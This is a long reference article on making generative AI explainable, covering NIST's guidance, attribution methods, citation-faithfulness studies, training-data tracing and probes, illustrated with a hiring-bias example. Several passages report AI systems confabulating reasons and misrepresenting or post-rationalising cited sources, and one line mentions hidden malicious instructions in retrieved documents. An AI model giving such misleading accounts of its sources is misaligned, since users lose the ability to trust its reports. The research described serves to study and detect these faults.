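# Improving the explainability of generative AI systems over time: methods, programmes and evidence

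## What explaining a generative AI system means, and what ongoing programmes promise

Explainability is the effort to give people a true and usable account of why an AI system produces what it does. A generative AI system is a model that produces text, images or other content, together with the prompts, tools and filters around it. Developers, the organisations that train models, want such accounts mainly to find faults. Deployers, the organisations that put someone else's model into a product or process, want them in order to decide where to rely on it. Both keep changing the system after release, so an account that was right at first may be wrong a few months later. Some organisations therefore treat explanation as continuing work rather than a one-off report.

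### From prompt to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer the model computes a new list for each token from that token's old list and the lists of the tokens before it. The lists computed along the way are the model's activations. After the last layer the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

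p(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the text so far is "The candidate is a strong" and the vocabulary holds only three words, with scores of 5 for "leader", 3 for "communicator" and 1 for "swimmer". The formula converts these scores to probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 percent. The software picks one word, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Image generators differ in the details, but they also use numbers learned in training.

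The model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Engineers design the layers and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights. It runs the model on a huge body of text, checks the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights towards answers that people or other models rated highly. If the finished model favours "leader" after a man's name, engineers can't fix this by deleting a line of code, because the tendency is spread across weights that also do many other things.

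Anyone who has a model's weights can record every step of its calculation, but the complete record is useless as an explanation because it contains so many unlabelled numbers. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers in each activation, for example, computes a million of these numbers for a single token, with no indication of what each one represents.

Asking a model for its reasons doesn't settle the matter, because the process that produced its answer also produces the reasons. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attributes confabulation, its term for confidently presented false content, to the way models approximate the statistics of their training data. It adds that a system can confabulate the logic or citations that seem to justify an answer. A reader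 may then trust a wrong answer more because it came with reasons.

### Three words that people mix up

The standard definitions in American policy come from NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, the agency's general, voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The chapter defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". Transparency is the extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it and its outputs. NIST adds that transparency can show what happened, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the result means for the user.

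A hypothetical case shows how transparency, explainability and interpretability differ. A staffing firm uses a language model to turn each job application into a two-line summary for recruiters, and the summaries call men "driven" more often than women. The firm is transparent if applicants can learn that a model wrote the summary, which version it was and what data went into it. Explainability concerns how the model got from the application to the word "driven". Interpretability concerns what a recruiter should take the word to mean, and why this applicant got it. The firm could publish everything it has about the tool and still be unable to explain a single summary. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but that an opaque one is hard to check for either, especially as it changes over time.

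Researchers use "interpretability" differently, to mean the study of a model's internal workings, which would fall under explainability in NIST's vocabulary. This difference causes much confusion between policy people and engineers.

The distinction between explaining one output and explaining general behaviour matters more in practice. The technical literature calls the first a local explanation (why did this summary say "driven"?) and the second a global explanation (what makes the word more likely over thousands of applications?). NIST's remedies divide in roughly the same way. It proposes to manage a lack of explainability by describing how a system functions, and a lack of interpretability by describing why it made a particular prediction or recommendation.

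Explaining a single output is different from explaining how a model generally behaves. If a man's name raises the chance that a summary includes the word "driven" by three percentage points on average, an applicant still doesn't know whether her name made the difference in her summary. Even a convincing explanation of her summary may depend on something unusual in her application that affects nobody else. Claims about the model's general behaviour therefore need evidence from many outputs.

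### Who the explanation is for

NIST wants descriptions fitted to the role, knowledge and skill of the people who operate, oversee or use a system. For generative AI, it helps to separate four audiences, because they can do very different things with what they learn.

Users, here the recruiters, have to decide whether to rely on a summary. They see only what is on the screen, and can at most ignore it or complain. The deployer, here the staffing firm, can rewrite the model's instructions, add a filter, switch supplier or drop the tool, but it often has no access to the weights. Auditors need evidence they can check without taking the firm's word, usually about a whole population of outputs, and their access depends on a contract or a law. Developers can change the weights and the training data, so findings about the model's internals are most useful to them and almost useless to a recruiter.

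The fault may also lie outside the model. NIST notes that generative systems often combine many third-party components and data sources, which makes it hard to trace a problem to any one of them. For example, the staffing firm's own prompt might ask for "punchy, confident" summaries, which a developer who studied only the model would not discover.

### The recommendation that joins explanation to upkeep

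The clearest official statement that explanation should be ongoing work is an entry in a table in NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI guide that NIST published in July 2024. The guide is a voluntary "profile" of the general framework, meaning that it applies the framework to one technology. It defines twelve risks and suggests actions against them under the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

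Action MG-3.2-001 is the first suggestion under subcategory 3.2 of the manage function. NIST there advises organisations to apply explainable AI techniques "as part of ongoing continuous improvement processes", so as to mitigate the risks of systems that nobody can explain. It gives six examples:

- analysis of embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text
- model compression or distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the large one
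- gradient-based attributions, scores for how much each part of the input mattered
- occlusion or term reduction, which removes words and compares the outputs
- counterfactual prompts, which change one thing in a prompt for the same purpose
- word clouds

Methods for explaining generative AI differ in what they show and what access they need. A word cloud shows which words occur often, which hardly explains a mechanism. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, while anyone who can send a prompt can delete a word from it, send it again and compare the outputs.

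The entry falls under Subcategory 3.2, which covers monitoring pre-trained models, those a developer has already trained and others build on, as part of regular maintenance. NIST assigns this subcategory to the roles of deployment, operation and monitoring, and third parties. The advice therefore applies largely to organisations that run somebody else's model, which are the least likely to be able to use half of the techniques. NIST does acknowledge in general terms that an action relevant to developers may not be relevant to deployers.

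NIST tags each action with the risks it relates to. MG-3.2-001 has a single tag, harmful bias and homogenization, which covers the amplification of social biases, gaps in performance between groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform. MS-2.9-001, a very similar action under the measure function, has a different tag.

| | MG-3.2-001 | MS-2.9-001 |
|---|---|---|
| Subcategory | Monitoring pre-trained models in regular maintenance | Explaining, validating and documenting the model, and interpreting its output in context |
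| Suggestion | Apply the techniques in continuous improvement, to mitigate risk | Apply the techniques and document the results |
| Techniques | The six above | The same, without word clouds |
| Risk tag | Harmful bias and homogenization | Confabulation |

Neither entry gives a reason for the difference, and the rest of the profile offers little support for the possible rationale that documentation helps people spot false statements while upkeep helps them correct bias. For each of the twelve risks, NIST also names the characteristics of trustworthy AI that bear on it. "Explainable and interpretable" appears under confabulation but not under harmful bias. It also appears under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, a risk that neither action has as a tag. The tags are best read as pointers for an organisation sorting its work, not as findings that a technique reduces a risk.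 Anyone citing NIST can say that MG-3.2-001 links explanation to bias, but not that it covers misuse or a model that hides what it is doing.

The July 2024 edition of the profile still seems to be current, since NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which includes news from April 2026, lists no later one. NIST is, however, revising the parent framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note that now opens NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The instruction does not cover the profile, so it is unclear whether a tag for harmful bias would remain after a rewrite.

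Werner (2024), in *Profiling the Future*, a company blog post with an update from March 2026, claims that NIST released a discussion draft of a generative AI profile in November 2025. NIST's own page does not mention such a draft, so the claim deserves little weight. Searches could also miss a new profile because federal terminology has changed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that a recent executive order has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIST (2026) issued a November draft on attacks against AI systems as an "SI Report".

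### The argument behind the recommendation

NIST's general framework gives a brief reason why explaining a system should make it less harmful. It states an "underlying assumption" that *perceptions* of negative risk come from people's inability to make sense of a system's output. But explanations can change perceptions without changing the risk. A recruiter who gets a fluent explanation with every summary may worry less, even if the summaries are as skewed as before. NIST adds that people can debug, monitor and audit explainable systems more easily. This supports the recommendation better, but easier debugging does not by itself reduce harm.

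The missing steps can be filled in as follows. The reconstruction is this reference's own, and NIST has not endorsed it.

1. The explanation is true of the model.
2. Someone who is able to act on the explanation understands it.
3. The action that this person takes lowers the harm.
4. The result survives the next change to the system or its use.

Continuing explainability work lowers risk if all four steps hold, but if any step fails, the argument no longer supports that conclusion. Confidence in each step also doesn't justify equal confidence in the conclusion. If, hypothetically, each step had an 80 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

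The word "ongoing" in NIST's text is relevant to the last premise but doesn't guarantee that it holds. Repeating the analysis after each update produces a new explanation, which must also be true, reach the right person and lead to a change that works. An organisation that repeats a misleading analysis every quarter is running a continuous process without improving anything.

A fair objection to this scheme is that harm can fall without any explanation. The staffing firm could swap male and female names in a thousand applications, count how often "driven" appears, and reword its prompt until the gap closes, without learning what caused the gap. The third premise is therefore more demanding than it looks, because the action has to reduce harm by more than plain testing would have. The line between testing and explanation is blurry, since swapping names is itself a counterfactual prompt, a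 method on NIST's list. An explanation adds something when it leads to a better fix or helps people predict failures in cases nobody thought to test.

Suppose the firm's analysts look for an explanation by deleting the first names from a batch of applications. They find that "driven" appears less often in the men's summaries and conclude that the model is responding to names.

They could be wrong. An application without a name is unusual, and the model may write blander summaries of unusual documents regardless of who sent them. If so, when the firm removes names from every application, the model will use "driven" less often for everybody, and the gap between men and women will stay the same.

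Or the analysts are right, but their finding goes to the recruiters as a coloured heat map. The recruiters can't change the model's inputs, and the engineer who can change them has never seen the map.

Even when an explanation is true and the engineer understands it, the remedy can fail. The engineer may remove the names, and the model may then produce the same skew from the next best clue, such as a women's college or a football club.

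Alternatively, the remedy works at first. The engineer removes those clues too, the gap closes in March, and the firm files its report. In June the supplier puts a new model behind the same product name. This model responds to differences in how men and women describe their own work, so the gap reopens. The recruiters still rely on the March report when they read the summaries.

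## Explaining an output by its prompt, its documents and its training data

One of the simplest ways to explain a model is to change its input and see how the output changes. The staffing firm's analysts did this when they deleted first names from job applications and counted how often "driven" appeared in the summaries. Inputs include the prompt, any documents the system fetches and the text on which the developer trained the model. Methods that link an output to these inputs cover nearly everything on NIST's list. Most treat the model as a closed box, so people without its weights can use them, though often in a weaker form.

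### Removing words from the prompt

Occlusion means removing a piece of the prompt and measuring how far the score of the output falls. The usual score is the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a fixed piece of text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an application contains the phrase "captain of the football team" and that its summary begins "A driven graduate". The analysts keep those three words fixed and have the model score them after the full application, which gives a log-probability of −2.0. After the same application without the football phrase, the score is −3.5. The ratio of the two probabilities is

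exp(−2.0) / exp(−3.5) = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5

so the phrase made this opening about 4.5 times likelier. Its probability rose from 3 percent to 13.5 percent, which means that the model would usually have written something else even with the phrase in place.

Occlusion takes one run of the model for each piece removed, plus one for the full prompt. It also requires the model's probability for a text the analyst has chosen, which not every supplier provides. Without that probability, the analyst has to generate a few hundred summaries with the phrase and a few hundred without it, and compare how often the opening appears.

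As with the applications without names, a score may drop only because the altered input is unusual. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) made this point about images. Occlusion also misses causes that can substitute for each other. Another application, for example, mentions both a football captaincy and the presidency of a rowing club. The log-probability is −2.0 with both phrases, −2.1 with either one alone and −3.5 with neither. Removing one phrase at a time lowers the score by only 0.1, so an analyst would conclude that neither matters much, although removing both lowers it by 1.5.

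Shapley scores, which come from the economics of sharing costs, handle this kind of overlap better. The analyst starts with none of the phrases, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much each one raises the score. The Shapley score of phrase *i* is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(phrases before *i*, plus *i*) − v(phrases before *i*)]

Here *n* is the number of phrases, the sum runs over all *n*! orders, and *v* is the log-probability when only those phrases are present. In the example, the football phrase adds 1.4 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.75. The rowing phrase also scores 0.75, and the two scores add up to the full 1.5.

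The number of model runs needed grows very fast, since 20 phrases make about a million combinations. Analysts therefore sample some of the orders, but each order takes one run per phrase or sentence, so 50 orders of a 200-sentence document would take 10,000 runs. Most of those runs use prompts with large parts missing. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such unnatural inputs could distort the scores.

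### Following the gradient

A developer who has the model's weights can avoid most of these runs by computing gradients. The gradient of a score is how fast it would change if a number in the input changed slightly, and ordinary training software computes this for all the input numbers at once. In a language model, these numbers come from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the software looks up for each token.

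Plain gradients can give no credit to an input that clearly mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises in step with its input from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though an input of 0 would have produced an output of 0 instead of 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

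IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

*F* is the score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input a credit of 1, which equals the change in the output. For suitably smooth functions, the credits of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral in steps, which Sundararajan and colleagues report takes 20 to 300 calls to the model.

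The baseline is a weak point. For text, analysts often use an embedding of zeros, and neither that baseline nor the points between it and the input correspond to words. The mathematics also doesn't settle how to divide credit among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues presented integrated gradients as the only method in its family that satisfies certain reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer new proofs from different axioms. Sensible methods can also disagree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley scores split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

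Completeness can also fail in practice. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested integrated gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. As the input moves along the line, the router's choice jumps between blocks, and gradients don't capture these jumps. Over 60 questions, the median gap between the summed credits and the true change in score was 56 percent with 20 steps, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200, although more steps should have made the sum steadily more accurate. When Nguyen held the router's choices fixed, the gap fell smoothly to 17 percent at 200 steps. The ranking of the tokens was still much better than a random one, so the method still has some value, but its scores are not reliable as exact shares.

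### Changing one thing in the prompt

A counterfactual prompt replaces part of the original prompt instead of deleting it, which keeps the prompt natural. For example, a firm can submit the same application under the names James and Emily and compare the summaries. This requires only ordinary access to the product and tests all of it, including the firm's own instructions and filters. NIST suggests such prompts for measuring bias.

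The main drawback is the number of repetitions needed, because the model writes a somewhat different summary each time. Suppose "driven" appears in 24 of 100 summaries for James and 18 of 100 for Emily. The standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 summaries for each name and the same percentages, the standard error would be about 1.3 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation, though the result would still cover only one application.

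It is hard to change only one thing in a text. Replacing James with Emily changes the apparent gender, but a first name can also suggest age, class or nationality, so a careful test uses many pairs of names. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes software that writes varied and realistic counterfactual texts, as well as methods that look for edits that flip a model's prediction. A flip is easy to misread because, in a borderline case, a trivial edit can change the result even though the rest of the application had most of the influence.

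### Surrogates, embeddings and word clouds

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a complex one and that people can read in its place. To build a local surrogate, which covers a single prompt, the analyst makes a few dozen variants of the prompt, records the output or its score for each, and fits a simple formula that predicts the result from which pieces of the prompt were present. A global surrogate needs thousands of examples because it covers a whole task. For example, the firm could train a small decision tree to predict from an application whether the summary will contain "driven".

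Distillation, which NIST lists alongside surrogates, helps with explanation only if people can understand the smaller model it produces. A distilled neural network takes less compute to run but is usually about as opaque as the original.

Both kinds of surrogate can work without access to the model's weights, and both can predict well for the wrong reasons. If most of the football captains in the firm's files are men, a decision tree may split on football when the language model is responding to first names. The tree's predictions will be correct for those men but wrong for a woman who captained her team.

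Analysts compare embeddings by measuring how close the lists of numbers for different texts are, often by the cosine of the angle between them, and looking for clusters. The firm might find that summaries of men and women form separate groups. This takes little computing and needs nothing from the supplier, because any embedding model will do. But clusters from a separate embedding model reflect how that model represents the summaries and are not evidence of how the generator produced them. Closeness is also a poor guide to cause, since a sentence in an application can resemble a sentence in the summary without having affected it.

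Word clouds only describe text. Two of them side by side might show someone that "driven" is common in the men's summaries, but the clouds would look the same if a human clerk had written every summary.

### Why generated text is harder to explain than a label

Researchers developed many of these methods for classifiers, which produce one label with one score. As *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) notes, extending them to generative models is less straightforward because the output is a sequence. One solution is to add up the log-probabilities of all the output tokens and treat the sum as the score, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does:

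log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the output *y*. The sum includes every token, so if the firm is worried about one word in a 30-token summary, the other 29 tokens can mask that word's contribution. Analysts often do better to score only the phrase in question.

The formula also shows that every output token becomes part of the input for the next one. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already generated help to predict "noir" and may get most of the credit for it. But someone who wants to know which English word "noir" translates is looking for "black". On 120 short questions, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier words received 29 percent of the credit, the question 25 percent, the system prompt 10 percent, and formatting markers the rest. When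 Nguyen allowed only the prompt to receive credit, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed.

This matters when someone is trying to fix an error. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the attribution map gives most of the credit to the words just before it. The source document may still have contributed, because it may have shaped those earlier words. To find a fault in the source, the analyst has to hold the earlier words fixed and divide the credit among the parts of the source alone.

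Settings that seem merely technical also change the result. Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens twice for the same output word, first using the word's raw score before conversion to a probability and then using its log-probability. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57, where 1 would mean they were identical. An organisation that compares heat maps from March and June therefore has to keep the score, the baseline and the eligible words the same, or it may report a change in the model when only the software settings have changed.

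Because generation is random, researchers must also choose between scoring a fixed continuation and generating new outputs. Scoring a fixed continuation avoids the randomness, but the model may rarely write that continuation. Generating new outputs reflects what users will see, but it requires many more runs and makes the comparison noisier.

Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CafGa* that scoring a long text word by word is inefficient and misses meanings that spread over several words. Their tool lets the user group words into larger units. The grouping becomes part of the explanation, because a phrase such as "not a team player" loses its meaning when it is split.

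Finally, the analyst has to decide what to compare the output with, such as why the model wrote "driven" rather than "diligent", or rather than no adjective at all. A football captaincy could raise the probability of "driven" and "competitive" equally. The captaincy would then help explain why the summary has a word of this kind, but not why that word is "driven" rather than "competitive".

### Citations to documents

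Many systems search the web or a private collection, paste what they find into the prompt and write an answer with citations. Developers typically train or prompt the model to write these citations, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) explain in *ContextCite*. Each citation is therefore generated text that somebody has to check, though readers naturally take it as a record of where a statement came from.

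*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three checks: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. In some settings, invented sources now seem to be a smaller problem than real sources that don't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations by AI agents working on biomedical research questions and found that only 0.7 percent pointed to records that don't exist, but 15.9 percent of the real ones did not support the claim. The model that judged support read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full papers.

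*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count. The researchers put 11,200 questions from 28 online expert communities to ten models with web search, downloaded the cited pages where they could, and evaluated 761,495 citations. The answer misrepresented the cited page in 30.6 percent of them, with rates from 12.3 to 44.9 percent depending on the model. Another language model did the grading and agreed well with human graders on samples. It also found that 27.1 percent of the citations were to an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog on a medical question. A model's rates for the two faults often differed. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8 percent of the time but misrepresented 42.3 percent of its pages, while the Claude Haiku model had the lowest rate of misrepresentation but chose unsuitable sources 30.1 percent of the time.

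Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because many of the pages they couldn't download were forum pages, which are more likely to be problematic. This is a good reason to treat the rate of unsuitable sources as a lower bound, but a weaker one for the rate of misrepresentation, since a model can quote a bad forum post accurately.

Other measurements are both higher and lower. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, found that between 50 and 90 percent of medical answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracies of 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with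 search. Part of the spread comes from the unit counted, such as whole answers or individual statements. If each of an answer's five statements independently has a 10 percent chance of lacking support, the answer has a 41 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

The strictest definition of failure gives the lowest rates. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had recently changed, asked models about them in several ways, and counted a citation as a failure only if the cited page contradicted the answer. This happened in 2.6 percent of graded answers from GPT-5.6 Luna with its normal web search. When seven model configurations received identical search results, the rates ranged from 1.0 to 9.4 percent. The required answer format probably reduced errors, and the researchers treat Luna's failures with its normal search as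 likely lower bounds.

Walters and colleagues also examined why answers were out of date. Luna opened no page in 53.6 percent of its searches and answered from the snippets in the search results. In one case it confirmed that Alex Chriss was still chief executive of PayPal, five months after his successor took over, and cited an outdated article on the company's own site. Across the seven configurations, 6.4 percent of answers from snippets alone were out of date, compared with 1.3 percent when the model cited a page it had opened. This difference doesn't prove that relying on snippets caused the errors, because harder questions might lead to both, so the researchers also put the right page directly into the prompt. On 50 sports claims, one model endorsed 14 outdated ones when it had to find the page itself and none when it was given the page. A deployer could act on this result without understanding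 anything else about the model.

Citations are also less stable than they look. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that research on citation quality has largely ignored whether a system cites the same sources when someone repeats a question. Revision can also remove citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's research agent lost an average of 11.2 citations and 7 supported claims when it revised a report, and Perplexity's Sonar agent left no citations in 68 percent of the reports it revised after reviewing its own work.

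### Which documents the model used

A cited document can support a statement that the model would have written without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). The model answers from what it learned in training and attaches a document that happens to support the answer. They found that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful in this sense. According to Walters and colleagues, that figure comes from a single open model and deliberately altered documents, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is in products.

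Cohen-Wang and colleagues built ContextCite to find the passages that caused a model to make a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no passage supports the false statement, but an engineer still needs to see the sentence that caused it.

ContextCite is a local surrogate. The software splits the documents into sentences and makes random versions of the prompt, each with about half of the sentences missing. For every version it has the model score the original statement, which gives a probability *p*. Then it fits the formula

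log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where *v*ⱼ is 1 if sentence *j* is present and 0 if it is missing, and *b* is a constant. The weight *w*ⱼ is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, where removing the sentences one by one would have taken 98.

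Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models with question-answering and summarisation tasks. Removing the sentences it ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the statement more than removing those chosen by gradients or embedding similarity. Attention weights, which models use to combine information from different tokens, did almost as well on one model but poorly on the other. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential sentence more than 95 percent of the time. That test covered only attacks that had already changed the answer, so it doesn't show how well the method prevents attacks. The formula adds up the separate effects of sentences, so it can mislead when two sentences matter only in combination.

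### Tracing an output to training data

If a model answers from what it learned in training, no document in the prompt will explain the answer. An ideal experiment would remove one training document, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents, so influence functions estimate the result:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

*L* is the loss, which is high when the model predicts a text badly. The two gradients ∇L show how the loss on the output *z*′ and on the training example *z* would change if each weight changed slightly. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Its inverse is used to estimate how those weights would shift if *z* counted slightly less in training. A high score means the model would probably have predicted the output less well without the example.

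For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers use approximations. Anthropic scaled the method up to language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). It still required so much computation that the researchers had to study models smaller than the assistant whose answers they wanted to explain, and they warned that their conclusions might not carry over. They also looked only at the first stage of training, before the model became an assistant. *TiKMiX* (2025) still describes the computation needed to score individual examples as prohibitive in large-scale training, and proposes scoring whole groups of data instead.

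The theory also has gaps. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks, and that the usual fixes change the quantity the formula estimates. Even the ideal experiment gives inconsistent results, because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance.

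Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by training two small models, one with and one without the training sentences that had a given property, such as a particular grammatical construction or a fact. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the property, they could check whether influence functions picked out the same sentences. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property. In earlier studies that they review, an ordinary word search was better than influence functions at finding documents that state a fact. In another earlier study, such documents were among the 500 most influential only 30 to 55 percent of the time.

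The scores may still be correct, because a model could learn to complete "The capital of Poland is" partly from sentences about other capitals. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar gap between the examples that influence an answer and those that state it, which narrows as models grow. Someone who wants to correct a false answer by deleting its source may therefore find no single document to delete. The paper also reports that no single attribution method does best on every task.

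Text matching is much faster because it doesn't estimate influence. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* for the open OLMo models. It finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps those made up of the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. A sorted index lets it search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer. The method misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that it failed to trace longer pieces of code once someone had renamed the variables.

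Liu and colleagues warn users not to read a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. Suppose the summary calls an applicant "a natural leader with a passion for excellence", and OLMoTrace finds the phrase in a CV from 2014. If thousands of other CVs contain it, removing this one would change nothing. The model may also have assembled the phrase from its parts, and would have written it even if it had never seen the whole phrase. If the question is why the summaries use such phrases more for men, the cause may lie in documents that don't contain the phrase. A match does establish that the words were in the model's training data, which can be enough for a copyright dispute or for tracing a leaked phone number.

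### What a deployer can do through an API

An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends prompts to a supplier's model. Some APIs return only text, while others also return some probabilities, so the staffing firm's options depend on its contract.

| What the firm has | Methods it can use |
|---|---|
| Prompts and text outputs | Counterfactual prompts; occlusion and surrogates based on repeated outputs; embedding comparisons; word clouds; checking citations against the pages |
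| Also the probability of a text it chooses | Occlusion and Shapley scores from log-probabilities; ContextCite |
| Also the model's weights | Integrated gradients |
| The full training data | Text matching, as in OLMoTrace |
| The weights and the training data | Influence functions |

Even with text alone, the firm can do more than the table may suggest. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a surrogate that attributes outputs to sentences without access to the model's internals, partly because repeatedly changing the prompt takes so much computation in generative tasks. The firm could use less computation by first swapping names in a large batch of applications, then using occlusion only on those where the swap made the most difference.

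If the firm instead runs a model with public weights on its own machines, it can also compute probabilities and gradients. The training data is harder to get because developers often keep it secret. OLMoTrace works for the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, makes the training data available.

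## Explaining an output by the model's internal activity

Suppose the staffing firm's tests show that naming a women's college in an application makes "driven" less likely in the summary. The model might infer the applicant's gender from the college, and it would then probably use some other clue if the name were deleted. Or it might associate that college with quieter adjectives, and deleting the name would solve the problem. Testing more prompts might eventually distinguish these two mechanisms, but someone who has the weights can also examine the activations between the input and the output.

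Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's list of numbers. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then works on that list alone. Both parts add their results to the list. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number from the list and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, back to the list.

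### Probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one property from an activation. Say the firm now runs a model with public weights, and its analysts want to know whether the model registers gender when they remove the names. They label 2,000 nameless applications with the applicant's gender, run them through the model and save the last token's activation *h* at one layer. Then they fit this formula on half of the applications and test it on the other half:

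p(woman | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *w* is a list of coefficients as long as *h*, *b* is a constant, and *w* · *h* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If an activation had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and the fit gave coefficients of 2 and −1 with a constant of −1, *w* · *h* + *b* would be 1.5 and the probability 82 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an even cruder version, which averages the activations from many texts about cats and treats the direction of that average as "cat".

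If the probe is right 90 percent of the time on the held-out applications, the activations contain information about gender, but that information may not affect the summary. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, reduces much of the field to the questions of what a network knows and what it uses. A probe answers only the first question, because the model's later layers may not use the information the probe detects.

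The probe may also do some of the inference itself. An activation could record football, rowing and a women's college separately, and the probe could learn to combine them into a guess about gender that the model never makes. As a baseline, analysts can train a second classifier on word counts alone. If it does just as well, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model itself infers gender.

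To test for use, the analysts can erase the probe's direction from the activation and let the model carry on from there:

*h*′ = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

If the gap in "driven" shrinks, the model was probably using information along that direction, though not necessarily gender alone. If the gap stays, the model may still be using gender, because it may hold the same information in other directions too. These limits matter little when a probe serves only as an alarm, because a reliable correlation is enough. Google has used probes this way to look for misuse of Gemini.

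### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders search activations for recurring patterns without labels, whereas a probe can find only a property that someone has labelled. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. If so, some neurons must serve several concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also have several meanings (be "polysemantic") when the model has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

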